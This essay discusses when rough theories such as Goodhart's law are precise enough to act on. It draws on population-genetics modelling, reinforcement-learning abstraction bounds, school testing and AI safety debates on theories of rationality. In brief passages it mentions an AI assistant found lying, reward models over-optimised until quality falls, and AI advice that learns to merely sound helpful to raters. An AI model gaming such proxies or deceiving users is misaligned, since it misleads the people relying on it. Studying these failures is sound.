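Levins also gives an example in which imprecision did no harm. Early geneticists wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. In nature a gene's advantage varies, say between 0.001 and 0.01 per generation, but the effect of a varying advantage lies between the effects of those two constant values. In a simple model where the odds of carrying the gene grow by that fraction each generation, the gene takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population at the lower value and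 about 920 at the higher. Both are short compared with the history of life, so weak selection could account for evolutionary change at either end of the range.

The best-known critics of this argument are Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober. Plutynski (2006) recounts in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* that they defined the three virtues and then showed that a model can sometimes gain in one without losing in another. For example, a model of population growth that allows for crowding is more realistic than one that doesn't, and it is at least as general because setting the effect of crowding to zero gives the simpler model. They also feared that Levins's view would make the choice between models a matter of taste, with each model judged only by its own standards.

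Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that generality, realism and precision could increase together. A poor model can improve in every respect, and the trade-off appears only once the easy improvements have run out. He added that extra detail can even make a model less realistic. For example, plants need nutrients, but a modeller who replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium wrongly leaves out nitrogen. Similarly, saying that an exam omits some of what pupils should learn is safer than listing two neglected subjects.

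Plutynski takes the middle position that the trade-off is practical rather than a law of logic, which is enough for the present question. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, complains that most of this debate has been about how models represent things and has neglected the practical trade-offs that modellers face. An education authority with a fixed budget can get a precise curve for its own schools or a rough idea about schools in general, but probably not both. Orzack and Sober's worry about taste is still a useful warning, though, because someone who gives up precision still has to predict something that could turn out false.

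To guard against errors from simplification, Levins analysed the same problem with several models that simplified it differently and trusted the conclusions they shared. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He found in three different models that species in uncertain environments come to tolerate a wider range of conditions. By contrast, a standard growth equation implies that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, but adding a term for extra predation can reverse this result.

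The formal models of proxies can be compared in the same way. Advice to measure the goal separately is useful in nearly all of them, and at worst wastes a little money. Advice to optimise less hard fails in some models. For example, an employer whose interview errors follow a bell curve should still hire the top scorer. Comparing models does not protect against a false assumption that they all share, and most of these models assume that the goal stays the same while people pursue the proxy.

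### How much value a rough description loses

Research on artificial agents provides a formal version of "good enough". In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to another state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a reward one step later counts for 95 per cent as much, and the total discounted reward can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 20.

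Real problems often have far too many states to plan over, so researchers merge some of them and let the agent act identically in every state of a merged group. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study what happens when the merged states are only similar. In their main case, two states may go together if, for every action, the totals the agent could earn by taking that action and then behaving optimally differ by at most ε. They prove that an agent following the best plan for the simplified problem loses at most

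2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

compared with the best plan for the original one.

The proof has three steps. Merging misstates the value of an action by up to ε at each step, which adds up to at most ε ÷ (1 − γ) after discounting. The agent may undervalue the best action by that much and overvalue a worse one by the same amount, so it may choose an action worth up to 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) less than the best. It can make such a choice at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)².

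With γ = 0.95, the bound is 800ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 8 out of a possible 20. If ε is 0.025, the bound is 20, which is the most the agent could lose anyway, so it guarantees nothing.

Abel and colleagues tried the method on five small problems. In a problem where 100 states were linked at random, performance declined smoothly as they merged more states, because many other plans were nearly as good as the best. In a taxi problem, where the agent earns a reward only by delivering a passenger, merging didn't reduce performance until ε was a little above 0.02. Performance then collapsed, because the description had lost a detail the agent needed to complete the delivery. A small loss so far is therefore weak evidence that the next simplification will also do little harm.

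These experiments show that good simplifications exist, but not how to find them. Abel and colleagues built each one after solving the full problem, too late for it to help with the solution. They also prove a bound for merging states with similar immediate rewards and transitions, and this similarity can be checked without solving the problem. But for 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing once ε, the allowed difference between merged states, exceeds about 0.000013.

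The definition is still useful outside computing. Calling a test score "a Goodhart problem" merges several situations, such as a lucky year and a year of coaching. Suppose an independent test is worth 6 units to the authority if the score was luck and 7 if it was coaching, and doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases. The authority loses nothing by merging the two, because testing is the better choice either way. Now suppose it is choosing a remedy. Averaging scores over several years is worth 5 units against luck and −1 against coaching, while changing the style of the questions is worth −1 against luck and 5 against coaching. If the authority can't tell luck from coaching, each wrong guess leaves it 6 units worse off than the right remedy would have. Whether the two situations can be merged without loss therefore depends on the decision.

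### A decision that needs only a range

Suppose a school authority hears that a new programme has raised test scores, and is about to extend it to every school. If the gain is false, the extension will lose 20 units. An independent test costs 1 unit and, if it is reliable, will prevent that loss. With p as the probability that the gain is false, the net benefit of testing is

20p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 5 per cent.

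From what it has read about score inflation, the authority believes only that p is between 20 and 80 per cent. That range is wide, but testing gains 3 units at the bottom and 15 at the top. No value in between would change the decision, so the authority has no reason to narrow the range first.

*What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) draws a related contrast between two ways of judging a model. One tradition in statistics uses how closely the model's output correlates with past data, regardless of the model's intended use. Decision theory instead uses the value of information, which is how much better someone could expect to do by learning more before acting. Here a more precise estimate of p would improve the model but have no value for the decision.

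The result depends on the test being reliable. Suppose the test catches only half of false gains and wrongly rejects a tenth of real ones, and rejecting a real gain also costs 20 units. The net benefit is then

10p − 2(1 − p) − 1 = 12p − 3,

and testing pays only if p is above 25 per cent. The authority's range now includes values on both sides of the threshold, so "between 20 and 80 per cent" no longer settles the matter.

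### A decision that needs a number

Suppose the authority, or a developer, has to choose how hard to optimise, and the benefit at pressure d follows Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). Someone who believes the earlier values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, will stop at d = 2.5 and expect a benefit of 1.25.

If β is really twice as large, stopping there yields 2.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.5) = 0. The same happens for any α and β, because doubling β halves the pressure at which the curve peaks, and the curve returns to zero at twice that pressure.

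| True β | Benefit from stopping at d = 2.5 | Best possible benefit | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.875 | 2.5, at d = 5 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25, at d = 2.5 | None |
| 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.04, at d ≈ 2.1 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.625, at d = 1.25 | All of it |

If β is above 0.4, stopping at 2.5 does net harm. Overestimating β is less harmful than underestimating it. Someone who thinks β is twice its true value stops too early but still gets three-quarters of the possible benefit, so on this curve it is better to stop early when in doubt.

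Goodhart's law in its strong form implies that optimizing a proxy harder first helps the real goal and then harms it, and Levins's preferred kind of model would include this pattern. But the peak could be at 0.1 or at 100, so knowing that there is one isn't enough to decide how hard to optimize.

The developer doesn't need an exact value of β either. An error of 20 per cent in β loses only 4 per cent of the benefit. If the developer knows that β is between 0.2 and 0.4, stopping at about 1.67 guarantees at least 89 per cent of the maximum benefit.

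Knowing that the curve bends is also much more useful when the developer can measure the benefit as d increases. If the true β is 0.4, raising d in steps of 0.5 gives benefits of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The developer sees no improvement at the third step and stops, having reached 96 per cent of the best possible benefit without estimating β. This works because the curve has only one peak, and it would work less well with the slow, noisy measurements available to schools.

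### Why the two decisions differ

The authority's estimate of p was vaguer than the developer's estimate of β. The range for p spanned a factor of four, whereas an error of a factor of two in β was enough to wipe out the benefit. Whether a rough abstraction is good enough therefore depends first on whether the best action changes within the plausible range, rather than on the amount of uncertainty. One can test this by working out the decision at both ends of the range, as the geneticists could for weak selection, and looking for a more precise theory only if the two decisions differ.

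If they do disagree, the next step is to compare how harmful each mistake would be. With the reliable test, an authority that tests unnecessarily wastes 1 unit, while one that skips a necessary test ends up 19 units worse off than if it had tested. Even someone with no idea of p might therefore test. Parker similarly argues that models need more careful assessment when wrongly accepting or rejecting them would have serious consequences. How serious a mistake is depends partly on values, so a parent and a finance minister may agree on every probability and still disagree on whether the same rough claim is good enough to act on. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment can take such values into account, but arguably only if it includes goals beyond knowledge.

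Knowing the mechanism matters when different mechanisms call for different actions, such as averaging scores or changing the questions. Levins noticed the same limit when he summarized environments by their "uncertainty". The summary was useful because variable weather, patchy habitat and scarce food had similar effects on species, but nobody can tell from the uncertainty alone which of them caused it. He therefore thought general models needed supplementary ones to connect them to particular cases. "Goodhart's law" also needs a supplementary model of the particular case before anyone uses it to choose a remedy.

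Finally, a rough guess is safer if its user would find out in time that it was wrong. Parker uses the term "direct testing" for trying a model in the kind of use evaluators care about and seeing whether it works. Sometimes this is impossible or unwise. Scientists should not wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model predicts how the radioactive material would spread, so they test it on other materials in other places. If the land around the reactor is more complicated than at the test sites, success at those sites is only weak support for using the model at the reactor. Evidence about an exam has the same weakness if it comes from another country. Feedback can also come too late for pupils who have already spent a year on test drills.

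The dispute over whether other researchers can build on a claim as rough as Goodhart's law is separate from the dispute over whether someone can act on it today.

### Goodhart's law against every metric

People often cite Goodhart's law to reject metrics altogether. For example, someone proposes publishing hospital waiting times or paying teachers partly by results, and someone else replies by quoting the law. This reply is incomplete because it leaves out what would happen without the metric.

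For example, an employer who hires on interview scores can expect a candidate who scores 4 to have an ability of only 2. The score overstates ability as much as the critic claims, but using it is still far better than drawing lots, which would give an average ability of 0.

Dropping a measure also rarely means using no proxy at all. If a school stops using test results to judge its teachers, the head will still form opinions of them, perhaps from how tidy their classrooms are or how well they speak in meetings. Teachers can work on these proxies just as deliberately as on test scores. The new proxies may be better or worse than the test. Unwritten proxies are harder to aim at, but also harder for an outsider to check.

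The critic may be right in a particular case. The repair worker's bonus did more harm than good, so her employer should drop it. But that conclusion comes from comparing the bonus with a flat wage, and with a smaller loss of care, the comparison would have favored the bonus. Goodhart's law also concerns pressure on a proxy, not measurement itself, so someone who takes it seriously has a reason to want more low-stakes measurements, like the national assessment that exposed the inflation in Texas's scores.

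A calculation shows what the critic would need to know. Suppose a metric brings a gain of 10 units if people game it only a little and a loss of 5 if they game it heavily, compared with having no metric. With p as the probability of heavy gaming, its expected value is

10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p,

so it is worth having unless p is above two-thirds. A belief that p is between 20 and 80 per cent was enough to justify the independent test, but it doesn't settle this question, because the value of the metric runs from 7 at one end to −2 at the other.

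The same belief does support a third option, which is to test the metric first. Suppose the authority can find out for 1 unit whether people would game the metric heavily, perhaps through a trial in a few schools with a separate test. If it then adopts the metric only when they wouldn't, this option is worth 10(1 − p) − 1. At 50 per cent that comes to 4, compared with 2.5 for adopting the metric straight away and 0 for rejecting it. Between 20 and 90 per cent, testing first is at least as good as either. The critic's rough suspicion therefore supports running the trial rather than rejecting the metric outright.

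## Whether progress needs a formal theory

A head teacher can act on a rough warning about test scores this year, but a researcher who wants to derive a series of results from it, each based on the last, may need a more exact statement. Some people therefore want more formal theory, and Sohl-Dickstein has called for formal links between machine learning and the other fields.

AI safety researchers have debated for years whether rationality will ever have an exact theory. Their debate is mostly about how an agent should reason and decide, and only occasionally about proxies, so its conclusions may not apply to laws of optimisation. For example, the formula for discounting a noisy interview score is exact whether or not anyone ever finds an exact theory of rationality.

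### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, one of these researchers, compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has exact equations. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the carts are made of. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Nobody has an equation that calculates a finch's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its whole environment.

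Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which has a simple formula, than like biological fitness. He doubted this view because people, animals and neural networks all seem to think in messy ways. He granted that people can solve problems evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest that intelligence follows a simple principle. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that doesn't mean fitness has a simple formula.

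His doubts extended to agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical theory of rational agents. Abram Demski, who worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the difference mattered little. Biologists treat fitness as very important without worrying much about how real it is, and they have built further theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the relative's gain, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Biologists can estimate the gain and the loss by counting offspring, without a formula for what makes an animal fit.

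Daniel Filan, who also took part, mentioned the Price equation, another exact result that takes fitness as an input. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, then

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness.

Suppose half the finches on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The average beak size rises from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. The equation also gives an increase of 0.5 mm, since the covariance is 1, the average fitness is 2, and it divides the first by the second.

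The same arithmetic works for proxies. Suppose half of all posts are calm and worth 2 units each to a reader, and half are angry and worth 1. If a platform shows each angry post three times as often as each calm one, the average benefit per post shown falls from 1.5 to 1.25. If creators then make their angry posts worse, so that each is worth only 0.6, the average falls to 0.95. The full Price equation has a second term for such changes in value. The equation would apply equally to a developer who picks the best of n answers or an authority that closes low-scoring schools.

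An exact equation that covers all three fields already exists, but it is only an accounting identity. Calculating the change in the goal with it requires knowing how the goal varies with the selection, which practitioners don't know. The coefficients in the reward-model experiments depend on the proxy, the data and the optimisation method, much as a finch's fitness depends on its island.

After Demski's reply, Ngo restated his worry. Engineers could calculate that 12 volts across 4 ohms gives 3 amps before anyone knew about electrons, so a precise law doesn't always require a deep theory. He was troubled by reasoning about the limit. Some animals are fitter than others, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and "perfect rationality" may not either. Demski answered that his field had inherited the idea of perfect rationality and was trying to break it down to suit agents with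 limited resources.

Ngo's worry applies fairly well to proxies, because many of the existing theorems describe what happens as a cut-off rises without limit or once a machine has finished maximising. No school comes close to either limit, and it isn't clear what perfectly maximising exam results would involve. A theorem about moderate optimisation pressure would be more useful to an education authority, even if its conclusion were less dramatic.

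### Building in layers

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that the dispute was really about what people can build on a theory. His argument has four premises:

1. People can stack many layers of ideas only on abstractions that predict very precisely.
2. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to it, about one layer up.
3. Theories of rationality will probably stay imprecise.
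4. The AI systems that matter are at least two layers above those theories.

He concluded that such theories would have little effect on how people build AI, though he had only weak confidence in parts of the argument.

His main example of layers is software. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the machine code underneath, because the result is almost always the sum. Programmers can add further layers until they have built a search engine, which nobody could sensibly explain in terms of logic gates. The theory of evolution, by contrast, supports the conclusion that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, and one sentence about selection explains why.

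Precision matters in a layered structure because each layer adds a chance of failure. Suppose a structure has ten layers that fail independently, and it works only if all ten work. It works 99 per cent of the time if each layer is 99.9 per cent reliable, but only 35 per cent of the time if each is 90 per cent reliable.

Filan objected that people can build on imprecise parts if they know how imprecise those parts are. A computer can keep working when some transistors fail, because the layers above allow for failures. If a part is right 90 per cent of the time, an engineer can use five copies and go with the majority, which is right about 99.1 per cent of the time. Ten such layers all work about 92 per cent of the time. An inexact mathematical theory with error bars could therefore support many layers.

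Shah doubted that the error bars would be narrow enough to help, because theories of how deep learning generalises rarely provide useful ones. Five copies help only if they make different mistakes. Unlike transistors, five reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably share some mistakes, and heavy optimisation favours exactly the answers that all five overrate.

Filan also challenged the idea that people can't achieve much with imprecise theories. Theories of management and of liberal government are much vaguer than physics, yet people have used them to run companies and found states. Shah replied that these achievements were one layer above the theories. That reply could become an excuse, since one can describe any success as needing only one layer, but Shah's test is whether someone can explain the result directly in terms of the theory. Most people could explain elections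 in terms of liberalism, but nobody could explain a search engine in terms of transistors. Filan acknowledged that people had developed the theories of management and liberalism through much experimentation, so the achievements weren't due to the theories alone.

Demski thought that high confidence might not require an accurate model. A good argument in computer security relies on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, and it usually doesn't require predicting exactly what an attacker will do. Shah answered that these assumptions must be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory can't provide much confidence in them. Exams illustrate his point. The results that Koretz and colleagues got from a second test suggest that teachers can coach pupils for unseen questions, though it would be natural to assume they can't.

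Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, disputed the claim that theories of rationality will stay imprecise. She argued that a general theory of intelligence can be simple even if brains are messy, just as one can expect a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible without expecting a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Another participant replied that good solutions can be messy even when the problem is clean. For example, the simplest method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the faster methods, which take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, are increasingly complicated. Kosoy answered that mathematicians can still understand these methods and prove how fast they are.

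Her best example is cryptography. People used secret codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and in the 1960s a sceptic could have called the subject too messy for one. Today cryptographers can show that many different systems are secure if a small number of well-studied conjectures are true.

Kosoy also comes closest of the participants to discussing proxies. She attributes the risk from AI to "Goodhart's curse", which she considers an extremely general property of optimisation, and concludes that making AI safe requires a general theory. If she is right, a simple theory could describe what schools and platforms have in common, even if they are as complicated as the coastline of Africa. But cryptographers have an advantage over education authorities, because they can design a code to suit their theorems, while an authority has to work with the teachers it has. AI developers are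 somewhere in between, since they design the training but don't choose everything the model learns from it.

### How many layers the decisions need

Even if Shah is right, his argument matters only for decisions that are several layers away from the regularity. Many of the decisions in machine learning, social media and education aren't:

| Decision | What it needs besides the warning that proxies can fail | Layers |
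|---|---|---|
| An authority adds a second test with no stakes | Nothing more | One |
| A developer stops training when a separate judge's ratings fall | A reasonably good judge | One |
| A platform surveys users before changing its ranking | Honest answers | One |
| An authority sets the stakes without a trial | The shape of the curve and its coefficients for these schools | Two or more |
| A developer vouches for a future model that nobody can test | How proxy errors affect training, how training affects the model, and how the model acts in new situations | Several |

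The counts are rough because nobody has defined a layer exactly. But the first three decisions pass Shah's test, since one sentence connects each to the warning. Shah was optimistic about conceptual research on the safety of machine learning because it applies directly to existing systems, so imprecise concepts may be enough.

Errors also build up less over a long chain of causes and effects if researchers measure each step. For example, higher stakes may change teaching, which may change what pupils learn, which may change their earnings as adults. Deducing the effect on earnings from a general law would be hopeless, but researchers can measure each of these changes, though the last takes decades.

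The case for theory is strongest when people have to get something right the first time. Shah accepted that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make the experimental approach look worse, because people could collect less evidence beforehand, but he still wasn't convinced that the theoretical approach would then be the right one. His doubt follows from his own argument, because the developer in the last row of the table needs the longest chain of reasoning and has the fewest chances to check it.

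### Natural selection before its mathematics

Those who think informal ideas are enough often cite natural selection. One participant in the debate argued that it gave biologists an explanation for why living things exist and are built as they are, and must also have transformed medicine. Shah thought the general idea would have had little influence without the mathematics that followed. Farmers had bred better crops and animals long before Darwin, and doctors would eventually have noticed antibiotic resistance anyway.

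The history partly supports both. Darwin published his theory in 1859, and most of the mathematics came in the early twentieth century. In between, biologists used the informal theory to make sense of fossils, anatomy and the distribution of species. But they couldn't use it to settle a quantitative question, whether selection was powerful enough to do what Darwin claimed. Many believed that offspring blend their parents' traits. If parents pair at random, blending halves the variance of a trait in every generation, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten generations, and selection soon has almost no variation to act on. Experiments on heredity showed that genes don't blend, and mathematicians could then calculate how fast a useful gene spreads.

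Goodhart's law may not deserve the same confidence as natural selection, however. In Darwin's theory, a population changes when individuals vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants leave more offspring. The claim that optimisation pressure weakens a proxy has no such list of conditions, because noise, unfamiliar circumstances, misunderstood causes and scheming opponents each weaken proxies under different conditions. The individual mechanisms are better candidates for that confidence. "If you select on a noisy measure, expect to be disappointed" is about as definite as Darwin's argument, and people could use it without the formula.

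Citing natural selection as a triumph of informal theory also introduces a selection effect, because people remember it for being right. For centuries, doctors bled their patients because of another informal theory, which held that an imbalance of four bodily fluids causes illness.

### Theory first

Supporters of formal theory prefer examples from physics. One reader answered Ngo with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group assumes that planets follow a simple rule and wrongly picks circles. The other thinks nature is too complicated for simple rules. In the story, the first group's successors eventually find the right orbits, because the second group has no way to make progress. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically and that astronomers can't experiment on them. Someone studying what makes people happy, or what makes a new company succeed,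 can make progress by trying things.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends a stronger version of the view that theory should come first. He wants to understand real agents but works almost entirely with mathematics, and he finds it hard to see how experiments would help at this stage. One critic responded that for every model that captures a real system, vast numbers of similar-looking ones don't, and only data can separate them. A defender pointed to Einstein's thought experiments and to Turing machines, the imaginary devices Alan Turing used to define computation, and added that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic replied that people trust such theories because experiments later confirmed them. Altair agrees that his theory is meant to be applied, but says that after more than three years he has nothing ready to check.

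Researchers who study proxies needn't wait in this way, because they already have systems to test. For example, Kwa and colleagues had a theorem predicting that quality would rise steadily if a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality fell instead, which led them to suspect that the errors depend on quality. The informal claim that "proxies fail under pressure" would have been consistent with the fall, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the cause.

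In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had once doubted. He thinks researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also believes the principles of agency are scale-free, meaning that the same principles apply to a person, a company and the parts of a single mind. If so, evidence from economics and politics could help with AI, and vice versa. He plans to describe an agent mathematically through the interactions between smaller agents inside it, and then search for these patterns in neural networks.

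*Hierarchical Agency* describes a good mathematical formalism for hierarchical agency as a critical missing piece in AI safety. It requires the formalism to use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

A theory like this could help determine whether lessons transfer between fields. If a teacher in a school system, a creator on a platform and a component of a language model were all the same type of object, a theorem about one might apply to the others. So far it is only a research plan. One reader expected current neural networks to be too messy to contain neat smaller agents, even if the theory worked. The theory would also leave out some failures, because proxies can fail without any agent responding to them. A noisy interview score misleads an employer even if every candidate answers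 honestly, and a wind gauge can fail in a storm.

Ngo knew the objections well, so his change of mind is some evidence that the case for theory is better than his original argument suggested. But it doesn't supply the theory, and what he expects of sociology has not yet been confirmed.

### Live Theory

Sahil, another AI researcher, and his collaborators propose an alternative to both formal theories and vague proverbs, which they call Live Theory. Formal results are useful because people can apply them without knowing how they were reached, as an engineer does with an equation. But a result made for everyone may suit nobody very well. Supporters of Live Theory think this is a serious problem for matters such as health and fairness, which they believe have no abstract theory.

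They propose using AI as a translator. Someone with an insight records it in whatever form suits them, such as equations, notes or a conversation, and an AI system adapts it to each person's situation when they need it. An economist, for example, would write the ideas for a textbook once, and each reader would get a version with examples from their own background. In a more ambitious example, a developer who discovers that an AI assistant has been lying collects philosophy on deception, technical research and biology on mimicry, and adds some work of their own. AI then adapts this material to each user's set-up and keeps adjusting the assistant.

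Applied to proxies, this might mean collecting what people know about score inflation, over-optimised reward models and divisive feeds without forcing it into common definitions. A head teacher would get advice about the style of exam questions, and a platform about testing a ranking on creators' whole audiences. This addresses the problem Cartwright found in Bangladesh, where the principle behind a nutrition programme may have been sound but teaching mothers was the wrong way to apply it. An AI system with information about who bought the food might have suggested including fathers and mothers-in-law.

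The group has mostly built prototype interfaces, and one sympathetic account describes Live Theory as barely existing at the moment. It also assumes that AI will become a cheap and reliable translator without being able to produce revolutionary ideas. If AI could produce new formal theories, one reason for doing without them would be weaker.

A more basic difficulty is checking the results. Mathematicians can check a theorem once, and everyone can use it wherever its assumptions hold. If AI adapts an insight for 1,000 schools, it makes 1,000 new claims. Suppose 5 per cent of them are wrong. An inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong claim, but won't know which of the other 940 are wrong. Each school could test its own version, but this would take about a year and might harm pupils in the meantime.

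Training the AI on schools' ratings of how helpful its advice seems would expose the advice itself to Goodhart's law. The ratings are a proxy, and the AI could learn to produce advice that merely sounds well suited to a school. Supporters of Live Theory expect human judgment to ensure that ideas fit the world, because people have something at stake. That may work for a textbook, which readers can judge as they go, but it is less reassuring for exam policy, where a head teacher may be pleased with advice that raises scores and improves nothing else.

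### Many local experiments

In *Uncontrolled*, Jim Manzi proposes another way to do without a compact theory. Physicists and chemists can draw general laws from a few experiments, but Manzi thinks this model doesn't suit psychology, sociology or economics. He would have policymakers continuously run many experiments in real settings and build up a collection of partial local theories. A participant in the rationality debate illustrated this with a well-known study in which shoppers who saw a large selection of jams bought less. Popular psychology turned this into a general rule that too much choice puts people off. Supermarkets, which run thousands of their own experiments, find that the effect of more choice depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

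This suits machine learning and social media better than education. A developer can train many versions of a model, and a platform can test many versions of its feed on different users, but a school system can't experiment nearly as much. Suppose the effect of an accountability policy depends on ten yes-or-no features of a school, such as whether teachers know the style of the questions. There are 1,024 combinations of these features, and testing each on 1,000 pupils would take over a million pupils. Someone therefore has to guess which features matter before the experiments begin. Even in rough form, the four mechanisms are useful here because they suggest looking at how noisy the test is and who gains from a high score.

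Running many experiments also creates optimisation pressure. If a platform tries 100 changes that have no effect on clicks and keeps the one with the best result, that change will appear to raise clicks by about 2.5 standard errors on average, purely by luck. Repeating the experiment would expose this error. But if a change really does raise clicks by making the feed harder to put down, the increase would appear again, so the platform would have to measure user benefit separately to detect the problem.
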